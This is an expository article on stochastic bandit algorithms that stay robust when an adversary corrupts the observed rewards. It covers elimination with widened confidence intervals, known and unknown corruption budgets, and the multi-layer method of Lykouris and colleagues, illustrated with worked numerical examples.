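# Stochastic bandits with adversarially corrupted feedback

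## Bandits, regret and the corruption model

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among K options, called arms, to collect as much reward as possible. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one arm and sees its reward, a number between 0 and 1, but not what the other arms would have given. In the basic version, the stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed probability distribution that the learner does not know, and each play of the arm yields an independent draw from it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine.

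*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the original motivation for bandit problems to a 1933 paper by Thompson on which treatment to give the next patient in a clinical trial. Most current uses are online. For example, a website chooses which advertisement to show. Each advertisement is an arm, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not. In any setting, the learner has to try arms that may be poor to find out whether they are, and it gives up reward each time it does so.

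All of this assumes that the observed rewards are actual draws from the arms' distributions. Since 2018, researchers have studied what a learner can still guarantee when an adversary falsifies some of them.

### Gaps, regret and elimination

Let μ(a) denote the mean reward of arm a, and μ* the largest of these means. The gap of an arm, Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a), is the average loss from playing a once instead of the best arm. Regret is the total of these losses over all T rounds, which equals the sum of Δ(a)·n(a) over the arms, where n(a) is the number of times the learner plays arm a. If regret is proportional to T, the learner keeps playing suboptimal arms in a constant fraction of rounds, whereas a good algorithm keeps regret far below this level.

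The learner's evidence about an arm is the average of the rewards it has paid so far. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its mean, turns that average into a confidence interval: the average plus or minus a confidence width. A common choice of width after n plays is

w(n) = √( ln(2KT/δ) / n ),

where δ is the probability of error that the learner accepts. K and T appear because there are K arms and up to T moments at which an interval could miss its mean, and the chances of all these misses together must stay below δ. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, illustrates the danger with archers: choose one for a contest on the strength of a single trial shot, and if there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably have a lucky day and win the place.

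Elimination is the simplest way to act on such intervals. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) designed it in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* to find the best arm in few samples, and it works just as well for keeping regret low. The learner plays the remaining arms in turn. When two arms' averages differ by more than the sum of their widths, one interval lies wholly below the other, and the learner permanently discards the lower arm. Once only one arm is left, the learner plays it for all the remaining rounds.

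Why this works takes only a few lines, and Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, sets them out in roughly this form. Suppose every interval contains its true mean, which has probability at least 1 − δ. Then the best arm survives, because the top of its interval is at least μ* and the bottom of any other interval is at most μ*. Now take a worse arm a that is still in play after n plays of each arm. Its average and the best arm's average differ by at most 2w(n), and each is within w(n) of its own mean, so

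Δ(a) ≤ 4w(n), and therefore n ≤ 16 ln(2KT/δ) / Δ(a)².

Each of those plays adds Δ(a) to the regret, so the regret from arm a is at most about 16 ln(2KT/δ)/Δ(a), which is of order log T/Δ(a) for each worse arm. A smaller gap makes the bound larger because the number of plays needed to tell two arms apart grows with 1/Δ², while each play adds only Δ to the regret. When the gap is so small that this bound is not useful, the regret from arm a is still at most Δ(a)·T. Slivkins combines the two bounds into one of order √(KT log T) that holds whatever the gaps are.

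As a running example, suppose arm A has mean 0.7 and arm B has mean 0.5, and each play gives a reward of 1 or 0. Let T = 1,000,000 rounds and δ = 0.01. Then 2KT/δ is 400 million, its logarithm is 19.81, and the width is √(19.81/n). The averages settle near their means, so the algorithm eliminates B once the gap of 0.2 exceeds 2√(19.81/n), after about 1,981 plays of each arm. The regret is about 396. The worst case under the bound above is 1,585, which is still small over a million rounds.

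### Between stochastic and adversarial rewards

The adversarial bandit is at the other extreme from the stochastic one, with rewards that follow no distribution. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe it as a rigged casino whose owner sets every machine's payout in every round, possibly maliciously. Regret here compares the learner's total reward with that of the single arm with the highest total reward. Algorithms such as Exp3, which choose arms at random and update the probabilities as rewards come in, keep this regret to order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, however the rewards are set.

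That protection is expensive when nobody is cheating. For the two arms above, √(KT) is about 1,400 at a million rounds and 45,000 at a billion, whereas the regret of elimination rises only from about 396 to 534. (The constants in front differ, so the growth matters here more than the levels.)

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, proposed a model between stochastic and adversarial bandits, in which most rewards are drawn from fixed distributions and a few are corrupted. Their leading example is click fraud. A bot repeatedly runs searches that trigger a certain advertisement and never clicks on it, so the advertisement looks unpopular and a competitor's is shown instead. Another example is fake reviews posted by rivals on a platform that recommends restaurants. They also count corruption that isn't malicious, such as building work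 next door that spoils a good restaurant for a few months. In all these cases, most of the data follows a pattern that an algorithm designed for fully adversarial rewards cannot exploit.

Other researchers adopted the model. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) credits the 2018 paper and a follow-up, *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019), with starting work on the subject.

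### The protocol and the budget

Each round of the 2018 model has four steps.

1. The learner fixes a probability distribution over the K arms.
2. Every arm's reward distribution yields a reward for the round, whether or not the learner is going to play that arm.
3. The adversary looks at these rewards, at the learner's distribution and at the whole history of earlier rounds, and replaces the rewards with any numbers between 0 and 1.
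4. The learner draws an arm from the distribution fixed in step 1 and sees the altered reward of that arm only.

The order of steps 3 and 4 makes this weak corruption, because the adversary knows each arm's probability but must commit before the arm is drawn. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies strong corruption, in which the adversary sees the chosen arm first. The learner benefits from the weak order only if it randomizes. If its distribution puts all the weight on one arm, the adversary knows the choice in advance and the two kinds of corruption are equivalent. This is the case for elimination, which plays its arms in a fixed rotation.

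The adversary has a budget C. With r(t,a) for the reward that arm a yields in round t and r̃(t,a) for the version after alteration,

C ≥ Σₜ maxₐ | r̃(t,a) − r(t,a) |.

C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any arm in each round. If the adversary falsifies all K arms in a round, only the largest change adds to C. A change counts toward C even if the learner never sees it because it drew a different arm. Each round adds at most 1, so C is at most the number of rounds that the adversary touches, and a visit from a click-fraud bot adds at most 1.

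Lykouris and colleagues require the cap on total corruption to hold on every possible run. Gupta and colleagues treat the total as random, since an adversary that reacts to events may corrupt more feedback on some runs than on others, and they state their bounds in terms of the total that actually occurred. Both papers focus mainly on learners that do not know C.

### Which rewards count

Regret can be defined in two ways because each reward has an original and an altered version. Clean regret measures the loss on the original rewards or their means. Observed-reward regret measures it on the altered rewards, for both the learner and the benchmark arm. Lykouris and colleagues use observed-reward regret and remark that their guarantee carries over to clean regret.

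The two can never be far apart. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, puts the difference at no more than 2C. The factor of two covers rounds in which the adversary raises one arm and lowers the other, so that the comparison shifts by twice the largest change. (Lykouris and colleagues give the difference as C, which seems to overlook this case.)

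By Ito's test, the right version of regret depends on whether the corruption changes the outcome itself or only the learner's observation of it. Building work makes a restaurant dinner worse, so a platform should count its effect, whereas a fake review does not change the food. Gupta and colleagues argue that click fraud and fake reviews both call for clean regret, since nobody wants an algorithm that gets its reward from fraudulent clicks. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) also adopts clean regret for the related problem in which the learner sees the rewards of all the options, since the corruption there affects only the feedback.

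The choice of regret measure matters little when the corruption budget C is small, but when C is large it determines which guarantees are possible. In an example from Lykouris and colleagues, two arms have a gap of 1, and the adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess, so it incurs about C/2 in clean regret, even if it knows C in advance. Every algorithm's clean regret must therefore grow at least linearly in C. Measured on the altered rewards, the same learner has no regret in those rounds, because both arms give the same reward. Exp3 can keep its √T-type guarantee at any level of corruption because that guarantee bounds observed-reward regret.

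Pseudo-regret compares the learner with the arm that is best in expectation, whereas plain regret uses the arm that turned out best on the actual draws. If two arms have the same mean, the clean pseudo-regret is zero whichever one the learner plays, yet after T rounds one arm's total reward will usually be ahead of the other's by order √T. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi explain that one therefore cannot in general hope for a bound on expected regret better than order √T, while pseudo-regret can be logarithmic.

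Pseudo-regret averages over runs, so a heavy loss in one run can be offset by another in which the learner beat the benchmark. For this reason, Lykouris and colleagues prefer bounds that hold with high probability. The objection has less force when regret is measured on the clean rewards. Gupta and colleagues add up the gaps of the arms the learner played, without averaging, and since no gap is negative, a loss in one run cannot be offset by a gain in another.

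### How plain elimination fails

Return to arms A and B, with means 0.7 and 0.5, and let an adversary set A's reward to zero every time A's turn comes round. A's average is then 0, while B's stays near 0.5. The learner discards A once

0.5 > 2√(19.81/n), that is, once n > 4 × 19.81 / 0.25 = 316.9.

So the algorithm eliminates A after 317 plays of each arm, around round 634. The timing varies by a few dozen plays between runs because B's average still fluctuates by about 0.03 at that stage.

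The uncorrupted rewards from those 317 plays of A would have added up to 317 × 0.7, or about 222, so the attack's total corruption is about 222. The attack only ever changes the reward of the arm being played, so the total is the same whether we count the largest change across all arms or the change to the chosen arm.

From then on the learner plays B. It plays B 999,683 times in all, losing 0.2 each time, for a regret of about 199,937, compared with 396 without corruption. A corruption budget of about 1/4,500 of the number of rounds has multiplied the regret by about 500. Corruption lowers the observed reward of the learner and the benchmark arm by the same total, 222, so expected regret here is the same whether it is measured with clean or observed rewards.

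The first step of the proof fails. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for the rewards that A generated, but the learner averages the altered ones. When the learner eliminates A, its interval for A runs from −0.25 to 0.25, well below 0.7. The error is permanent because the learner never plays A again and so can't collect the evidence that would correct it.

A longer horizon favors the adversary. The number of rewards to falsify grows only with log T, as Lykouris and colleagues point out, while the damage grows with T. At a billion rounds, the adversary needs 428 zeros and a budget of 300, and the regret is nearly 200 million. Narrower confidence intervals do not help either. Hoeffding's inequality would allow a width smaller by a factor of √2, but with that width A is eliminated after 159 plays, with a total corruption of 111.

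An adversary could also succeed with less than 222 units of corruption. If it also raises every reward of B to 1, the averages are 1 apart and 80 plays of each arm are enough to eliminate A, for a total corruption of about 96. UCB, the other classic stochastic algorithm, never discards an arm and always plays the one whose confidence interval reaches highest. With intervals of the same width, about 78 zero rewards from A, a total corruption of about 55, keep UCB from returning to A until the end of the million rounds. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) still calls standard algorithms of the UCB type "intrinsically brittle" to adversarial corruption.

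These attacks need so little corruption because of their timing. Seldin and Slivkins had earlier allowed some contamination, provided that it never cut the gap by more than half. Gupta and colleagues object that this rules out almost any corruption in the early stages of learning, which is when an attacker would act. If the learner had kept playing both arms, the 222 missing units would have had less and less effect on A's average. After n plays that average would have been 0.7 − 222/n, which overtakes B's 0.5 at 1,110 plays. The learner eliminated A about 800 plays too soon, and if it had known the corruption budget, it could have widened its confidence intervals enough to wait.

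## Known budget: elimination with widened confidence intervals

Suppose the learner knows the budget, or at least an upper bound C on the total corruption. An advertising platform could get such a bound from its fraud audits. If no more than 1,000 fraudulent visits a month get past its filters, the platform can set C to 1,000 for that month, since each visit adds at most 1 to the total. Lykouris and colleagues show that elimination then needs only one change, a wider confidence interval.

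### The widened interval

Take one arm after n plays. Each reward that the learner saw is the reward that the arm yielded plus whatever the adversary added or took away, so the average splits into two parts:

observed average = clean average + (sum of the n alterations) / n.

Hoeffding's inequality still applies to the clean average, which is within √(ln(2KT/δ)/n) of the arm's true mean. The learner cannot say anything statistical about the second part, because the adversary may choose the alterations however it likes. But their sum is at most C in either direction, so the second part is at most C/n. Adding the two limits gives the new width:

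w(n) = √( ln(2KT/δ) / n ) + C/n.

The formula also holds if C counts only the changes to the chosen arm, as Wang and colleagues define it, because the learner sees no other changes.

Quadrupling the number of plays halves the first term and quarters the second, C/n. In the running example, where the logarithm is 19.81, a corruption budget of C = 100 makes C/n the larger term for about the first 500 plays of an arm. With a budget of 1,000, it is the larger term for about the first 50,000.

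The attack that made plain elimination discard A after 317 zero rewards now fails. If the learner allows for the attack's total corruption of 222, the width after 317 plays is 0.25 + 0.70 = 0.95. The interval for A runs from −0.95 to 0.95 and the one for B from −0.45 to 1.45, so the learner keeps both arms. The adversary has used up its budget by then, so A's average recovers. After about 7,070 plays of each arm, B's interval lies entirely below A's and the learner discards B. The regret is about 1,415, compared with 199,937 for plain elimination under the same attack.

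### Why the guarantee holds

With probability at least 1 − δ, the clean average of every arm stays within √(L/n) of its mean for every number of plays n, where L = ln(2KT/δ). When this holds, each widened interval contains its arm's true mean, however the adversary uses its budget.

The rest of the proof is the same as for clean rewards, with the new width w(n). The best arm survives because its interval never lies entirely below another arm's. The algorithm has eliminated a worse arm with gap Δ by the time 4w(n) < Δ.

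It remains to find the n at which they fit. Setting 4√(L/n) + 4C/n equal to Δ and multiplying by n gives a quadratic equation in √n, with the solution

n = 4 ( √L + √(L + CΔ) )² / Δ² ≤ 16L/Δ² + 8C/Δ.

The inequality uses (x + y)² ≤ 2x² + 2y². When C = 0, the bound is 16L/Δ², the same as for plain elimination. Corruption adds at most 8C/Δ plays.

Each play of the worse arm adds Δ to the regret, so the regret from that arm is at most about

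16L/Δ + 8C.

Summed over the suboptimal arms, the clean regret is of order Σ log(KT/δ)/Δ(a) + KC. Corruption adds the term KC, which does not depend on T or the gaps. The gap cancels because the learner needs about C/Δ(a) plays of arm a to outweigh a total corruption of C, and each of those plays loses Δ(a).

The part of the regret due to sampling noise still grows with 1/Δ. Halving the gap in the running example from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the regret bound at C = 0 from 1,585 to 3,169. A budget of 1,000 raises the bound by nearly the same amount at both gaps, 5,847 at 0.2 and 6,313 at 0.1.

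All this holds with probability 1 − δ. Bounding expected regret requires a smaller δ than the example's 0.01, because regret could in principle reach 200,000 in the 1% of runs the guarantee doesn't cover, adding up to 2,000 to the expectation. Wang and colleagues set δ = K/T, which here reduces the addition to less than 1 and raises L only from 19.8 to 28.3.

### The two arms at four budgets

The table applies the formulas to arms A and B, with a million rounds and δ = 0.01 as before. The second and third columns give the limits that hold under any attack within the budget. The last column gives the regret when the learner allows for C but no corruption occurs. It assumes that the averages settle near their means, so the learner discards B once two widths fit inside the gap.

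| Budget C | Limit on plays of B | Limit on regret | Regret if no corruption occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,923 | 1,585 | 396 |
| 100 | 11,577 | 2,315 | 742 |
| 1,000 | 37,158 | 7,432 | 3,110 |
| 10,000 | 243,965 | 48,793 | 23,020 |

The first hundred units of budget raise the limit on plays by less than half. At that level, sampling noise still accounts for most of the limit. Raising the budget from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies the limit by 6.6, and for larger budgets the limit becomes nearly proportional to C.

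The guarantee stops applying when the budget exceeds about 21,900, which is about 2% of the number of rounds. With two arms in rotation, neither can have more than 500,000 plays, so at such a budget four widths still exceed the gap in the last round. The proof then does not rule out that the learner alternates between A and B to the end, for a regret of 100,000.

### From C/Δ to C

The 2018 paper states a weaker bound. In Theorem 1, Lykouris and colleagues give the regret of elimination with this width as order

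Σ ( log(KT/δ) + C ) / Δ(a),

where the sum runs over the worse arms. They state it for observed-reward regret, but this makes no difference to the order, because switching to clean regret changes the total by at most 2C. The difference from the bound above is that C is divided by the gap.

The division comes from a loose step in the proof. Their elimination lemma allows a worse arm (36L + 6C)/Δ² plays. But controlling the corruption only requires C/n to be at most Δ/6, which holds after 6C/Δ plays. In the running example with C = 1,000, the lemma allows about 168,000 plays of B, whereas the direct calculation gives 37,158. With C = 10,000, the lemma allows 1.5 million, more than the number of rounds.

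Near the end of their paper, Lykouris and colleagues remark that the gap can be dropped from the corruption term of Theorem 1, but they do not write out the proof. Wang and colleagues did so in 2024 for an algorithm they call SE-WR (successive elimination with a wide confidence radius). It eliminates an arm with gap Δ after 64L/Δ² + 8C/Δ plays, which gives regret of order Σ log(KT/δ)/Δ(a) + KC. They present this as an improvement on Theorem 1, which it is as a proved result, although the earlier remark had anticipated it.

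The improvement matters most when some gaps are tiny and a bound that contains 1/Δ is useless. In that case, pick a threshold ε. All arms with gaps below ε together add at most εT to the regret, however often the learner plays them, and every other arm adds at most 16L/ε + 8C. With ε = √(KL/T), the total is at most

17√(KTL) + 8KC,

which holds whatever the gaps are. The same calculation with C/Δ in place of C gives a bound of order √(KT(L + C)), in which the corruption multiplies a term that grows with T. For two arms, a million rounds and C = 1,000, the two expressions come to about 8,300 and 45,000 if we ignore the constants. Wang and colleagues prove bounds of both kinds for variants of SE-WR that stop eliminating after a preset number of plays.

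The factor K is harder to remove. The adversary can use its budget only once, yet the bound counts that budget once for each worse arm. This is because the learner has to compare every worse arm with the best one, and corrupting the best arm's rewards spoils all these comparisons at the same time. Lykouris and colleagues show that C in the term for arm a can be replaced by the larger of C(a), the total change to arm a's rewards alone, and the corresponding total for the best arm. To build its intervals this way with a known budget, the learner would need a limit on the corruption of each arm. An attack on a few mediocre arms would then affect only their own terms, but an attack on the best arm would affect every term.

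Gupta and colleagues sketch a known-budget method with regret of order C instead of KC under weak corruption, while Wang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid regret of order KC under strong corruption.

### An adversary who knows the next play

Lykouris and colleagues state their theorem for weak corruption, but their proof doesn't require the adversary to commit before the draw. On every run, it bounds the error in each arm's average by C/n, which covers the worst case where the adversary spends its whole budget on that arm. An adversary who sees the chosen arm first cannot cause a larger error.

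One step needs more care because the adversary's changes affect how long each arm stays in play, and therefore which clean rewards the learner averages. The adversary might seem able to bias these averages, for example by getting the learner to stop playing an arm after a run of unusually low clean rewards.

To see why this does not work, imagine that each arm comes with a list of T rewards drawn before the first round, and that the nth play of the arm reveals the nth entry. The adversary can falsify what the learner reads and influence how far down each list the learner gets, but it cannot change the entries. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all K lists and all T possible stopping points, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of the first n entries is within √(L/n) of the arm's mean for every arm and every n. When this holds, the rest of the proof is arithmetic and applies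 to any adversary with budget C, even one that has read all the lists in advance.

The widened interval therefore works unchanged under strong corruption. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) applies the same reasoning to a problem with related arms. Its adversary knows the true means and sees the chosen arm and the noise in its reward before deciding on a change. When the budget is known, the method also widens the confidence bounds by a term proportional to C. By contrast, the 2018 paper's method for unknown budgets uses dilution, which requires the adversary to commit before seeing the chosen arm.

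### When the assumed budget is too small

In practice, the learner must enter a value for C, and the true corruption may be larger. Suppose it enters 100, and the adversary sets every reward of arm A to 0 and every reward of arm B to 1. The observed averages are then 1 apart, so the learner discards A once twice the confidence width falls below 1, which happens after 372 plays of each arm. By then the adversary has used about 446 units of corruption. The learner plays B for the rest of the million rounds, for a regret of about 199,926. If it had entered 1,000, the same attack would have needed 2,440 plays of each arm and about 2,928 units of corruption.

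In both cases the fatal amount is well above the assumed one, and this is no accident of the example. For the learner to discard the best arm, a worse arm's average must be ahead by more than 2√(L/n) + 2C/n. Sampling noise can account for the first part of that lead, so the alterations to the two arms must supply more than 2C between them. The learner plays the two arms in different rounds, so the adversary has to pay for each alteration separately. The best arm is thus safe until the true corruption exceeds twice the assumed budget. (It also follows that a learner who trusts its value of C could use C/(2n) in the width without losing the best arm.)

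Beyond that point, the learner permanently discards the best arm, and its regret rises from a few thousand to a constant fraction of T. Wang and colleagues call this a "robust-or-not" separation and consider it unsatisfactory for practical use.

### When the assumed budget is too large

Overestimating C is safer than underestimating it, but it increases regret in every run. The last column of the table shows how much. On clean data, a learner that allows for 1,000 units of corruption has a regret of about 3,110, eight times the 396 of plain elimination. If it allows for 10,000, its regret is 58 times that of plain elimination. If it allows for more than about 46,900, which is still less than 5% of the number of rounds, it never discards B and its regret is 100,000.

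The same cost appears in an algorithm that does not eliminate arms. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each arm's mean, draws one value from each distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, protect it against strong corruption by raising the center of each distribution by C̄/(n + 1), where n is the number of plays so far and C̄ is the budget that the learner assumes. This is nearly the same correction as C/n, applied only upward, so that the learner does not write off a good arm whose rewards the adversary has lowered. Their bound on expected regret is of order

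√(KT log K) + KC̄ + K,

provided that C̄ exceeds the true corruption. The true corruption does not appear in the bound. The learner pays for what it assumed.

Xu and colleagues use this to choose C̄ when the budget is unknown. They set it to √(T log K / K), which makes KC̄ equal to the first term, so allowing for corruption at most doubles the main part of a bound the learner would have to accept anyway. Wang and colleagues similarly choose √(T/K) for SE-WR, which protects the learner against corruption of that order but not against much larger amounts.

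An allowance of √(T/K), which is about 707 for two arms and a million rounds, increases the worst-case regret over all gaps by only a constant factor. But for arms A and B, whose gap is 0.2, it raises the regret on clean data from 396 to about 2,390. The ratio of these two regrets grows with the horizon, because the allowance grows with √T while the regret of plain elimination grows with log T.

No algorithm can avoid this problem under strong corruption. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that if a learner's regret stays below some level R ≤ T/16 whenever there is no corruption, then a corruption budget of 2R is enough to make its regret proportional to T on some two-armed problem. Withstanding a larger attack therefore requires accepting higher regret when there is no corruption.

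Wang and colleagues tested SE-WR with a correctly specified budget on ten arms, with means from 0.9 down to 0.45, over 200,000 rounds. The attacker saw each choice and steered the learner toward a randomly selected worse arm. They report that, at budgets of 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000, SE-WR kept its regret sublinear while the comparison algorithms did poorly.

The result for C = 9,000 is hard to reconcile with the width in the theorem. Until the first elimination, each of the ten arms can have at most 20,000 plays, so C/n is at least 0.45 and two averages would have to be more than 0.9 apart to eliminate an arm. The true means differ by at most 0.45, and after 20,000 plays the attack can add at most another 0.45 to the gap between averages. With the theorem's width, the learner would have rotated through all ten arms to the end, for a regret of about 45,000. The experiments presumably used narrower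 intervals than the proof requires. This is common in bandit experiments, but it means that they do not test the guarantee.

Researchers still often assume that the learner knows C, especially in harder versions of the problem. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) assumes that the learner knows the budget, the set of actions and the number of rounds. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) relies on the same fact as the widened interval, that a fixed amount of corruption matters less as data accumulates. It leaves the case of an unknown budget to future work.

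Lykouris and colleagues treated the method as a starting point. They objected that its regret is proportional to C even when no feedback is corrupted, and they wanted a learner whose regret depends on the corruption that actually occurs.

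## Unknown budget: elimination in parallel layers

Lykouris and colleagues designed two algorithms to avoid extra regret from guarding against corruption that never occurs. The first is for a learner that knows C but may also face clean data, and it runs two copies of elimination at different speeds. The second is for a learner that does not know C, and it runs about log₂ T copies. Both algorithms assume weak corruption, and for both, C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward.

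### A fast copy and a slow copy

Each copy keeps its own averages, play counts and list of discarded arms. In every round, the learner picks the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. It then plays that copy's remaining arm with the fewest plays and records the reward only in that copy.

With L = ln(8KT/δ), and n for the number of plays of an arm within one copy, the widths are

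fast: √(L/n), slow: √(L/n) + 2L/n.

Neither copy's confidence width depends on the corruption budget C. The fast copy is plain elimination, so an adversary can make it discard the best arm with little corruption. The slow copy's width includes an allowance for corruption, but this allowance grows only with log T.

When the slow copy discards an arm, the learner removes it from the fast copy too, but the fast copy's eliminations have no effect on the slow one. Suppose an adversary gets the fast copy to discard A, the better arm of the running example. The learner then plays B in nearly every round. The slow copy still compares A with B, and when it discards B, the fast copy has no arms left. From then on the learner plays an arm that remains in the slow copy, in this case A.

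At a million rounds and C = 1,000, the slow copy would get only about 1,000 rounds, too few to discard B, so the examples in this section use a billion rounds. On clean data, the regret is about 1,330, with 562 from the fast copy and 770 from the slow one. The regret is the same at C = 10,000, because choosing the slow copy with a smaller probability delays its plays of B without adding to them. With widened intervals, the regret on clean data would be about 3,340 at C = 1,000 and 23,550 at C = 10,000.

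### Dilution

Such a small allowance is enough for the slow copy because the learner uses that copy in a random 1/C of the rounds, so on average it receives only 1/C of the corruption.

Let c(t) be the size of the adversary's change, in round t, to the arm that the slow copy would play next. (Elimination is deterministic, so the adversary knows which arm this is.) The adversary fixes c(t) before the learner draws a copy. The slow copy therefore receives corruption c(t) with probability 1/C and none otherwise, for an average of c(t)/C. Since the c(t) add up to at most C, the expected total corruption that the slow copy receives is at most 1.

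A small average does not rule out an occasional large total. The rounds aren't independent either, because the adversary can react to earlier draws. Lykouris and colleagues therefore look at the difference between the corruption that the slow copy has received and the amount expected. This difference is a martingale, a running total whose next step averages zero whatever has happened so far. Each step has variance at most 2c(t)/C, so the variances add up to at most 2. A Bernstein-type inequality, which bounds martingales with small steps and small variances, shows that the difference stays below ln(1/δ) + 2 with probability at least 1 − δ. Adding the expected amount gives

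corruption received by the slow copy ≤ ln(1/δ) + 3.

For δ = 0.01, the limit is 7.6, whether C is 1,000 or 10,000. The slow copy's interval width allows for 2L, about 56 in the example. This is well above the limit, so the intervals contain the true means.

### Why the adversary must commit first

The adversary may know the algorithm, the probability 1/C and the next arm in each copy's rotation, but must not know the result of the current draw. To change one reward that the slow copy uses, it has to change that arm's reward in about C rounds on average, and all these changes count toward its budget.

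An adversary that sees the chosen arm needs much less corruption. With C = 1,000, it first sets A's rewards to zero until the fast copy discards A, which takes 450 plays and about 315 units of corruption. Any later play of A must come from the slow copy, and the adversary sets those rewards to zero as well. The slow copy discards A after 839 of these plays, which take another 587 units. The total is about 900, within the budget, and the learner plays B for the rest of the billion rounds. If the adversary had to commit before the draw, the second stage alone would take about 587,000 units.

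Wang and colleagues conclude that designs based on random choice, including this one, do not carry over to strong corruption. *Contextual Search in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (2020), which applies the same layers to pricing problems, explicitly states the condition that the adversary knows all of the learner's past random choices but not the current one.

*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends both algorithms to ranked lists in which a user clicks on the first attractive item. It uses the same limit of ln(1/δ) + 3, but its protocol lets the attacker see the recommended list before altering the clicks. If the list includes an item the fast copy has already discarded, the attacker can tell that the slow copy is running. The limit therefore seems to require an attacker that commits to its changes before seeing the list.

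### The multi-layer race

If the learner doesn't know C, it can't set the slow copy's probability to 1/C. Lykouris and colleagues' solution is to try all the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on at once. The learner runs about log₂ T copies of elimination, called layers, and in each round picks layer ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ. (Layer 1 also gets the tiny probability left over.) All layers have the same width,

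w(n) = √(L/n) + L/n, now with L = ln(4KT·log₂T/δ),

where n again counts plays within the layer. The layers differ only in how often the learner uses them. Layer 1 gets half the rounds and finishes first, but it also gets half the corruption. Each further layer takes twice as long and receives half as much corruption.

When a layer discards an arm, the learner also removes that arm from every faster layer, so each layer's remaining arms are always a subset of the next slower layer's. If the learner draws a layer with no arms left, it plays any arm from the fastest layer that still has some and does not update the records.

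To see how this corrects mistakes, let ℓ* = ⌈log₂ C⌉, the first layer with 2^ℓ ≥ C. By the dilution argument, layer ℓ* and all slower layers each receive at most 1 unit of corruption on average, and with high probability no more than their confidence widths allow for, so they keep the best arm. The faster layers may discard it, but they can't remove it from layer ℓ*, because eliminations pass only from slower layers to faster ones. Layer ℓ* eventually discards every worse arm, which removes those arms from all the faster layers too. Any faster layer that had dropped the best arm is then empty, so the learner falls back on a layer that still has it.

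The learner never finds out which layer is ℓ*, and it doesn't need to, because ℓ* is used only in the proof. This is why the regret depends on the corruption that actually occurs.

### An example with 1,000 units of corruption

With arms A and B, a billion rounds and δ = 0.01, there are 30 layers and L is about 30.8. A layer that receives no corruption discards B after about 3,670 plays of each arm, or 7,340 of its own rounds. The table shows how long this takes and how much of a corruption budget of C = 1,000 the layer receives on average.

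| Layer | Share of rounds | Expected corruption, at most | Rounds until the layer discards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 500 | 15,000 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 31 | 235,000 |
| 9 | 1/512 | 2 | 3.8 million |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.98 | 7.5 million |
| 15 | 1/32,768 | 0.03 | 241 million |
| 18 | 1/262,144 | 0.004 | more than a billion |

Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, the proof relies on layer 10 and the slower layers. It assumes the worst case, in which layers 1 to 9 have all discarded A and play B until layer 10 overrules them. Layer 10 takes about 7.5 million rounds to do so, which gives a regret of 1.5 million. A learner that knew C and widened its intervals would have regret of at most about 8,200 under any attack with this budget.

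The proof's bound is loose here because an adversary with 1,000 units cannot mislead nine layers. Each layer's width allows for 30.8 units of corruption, and, as in the known-budget case, the best arm is safe until the corruption exceeds twice the allowance, about 62 units. Layer 5 receives about 31 units on average and has a negligible chance of receiving twice that, so it keeps A. It discards B after about 250,000 rounds, even if the adversary uses its whole budget to delay this, which limits the loss from the faster layers to about 50,000. A proof that used this slack would remove a factor of log T from the corruption term.

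Running many layers increases regret on clean data. Each layer finishes before the slower ones, so it has to discard B without their help, which adds about 734 to the regret. Seventeen layers discard B within the billion rounds, and the remaining thirteen together add about 760. The total regret is about 13,200, compared with 534 for plain elimination.

### Where the factor KC/Δ comes from

Take a worse arm with gap Δ in the two-speed algorithm. The slow copy needs on the order of L/Δ² plays of the arm to discard it. It rotates through up to K arms, so this may take K·L/Δ² slow rounds. A slow round comes up once in C rounds on average, which makes about KC·L/Δ² rounds in all. In the worst case, the fast copy has no other arm left and plays this one throughout, losing Δ each time. The regret from the arm is then of order

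KC · (L/Δ²) · Δ = KCL/Δ.

This is an average, but a high-probability guarantee must also cover unlucky draws. Lykouris and colleagues allow each wait for a slow round to exceed its average by a factor of order log(KT/δ), which adds a second logarithm to their bound. This extra logarithm looks avoidable. In the example with C = 1,000, the slow copy needs about 7,700 rounds, and the sum of that many independent waits has a standard deviation of only about 1% of its average.

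Theorem 2 of the 2018 paper gives the result for the two-speed algorithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is of order

Σ log(KT/δ)/Δ(a) on clean data, and KC · Σ log²(KT/δ)/Δ(a) under corruption up to C,

where the sums run over the worse arms. Theorem 3 covers the multi-layer race, which does not know C. With the same probability, its regret is of order

Σ ( KC·log(KT/δ) + log T ) · log(KT/δ) / Δ(a).

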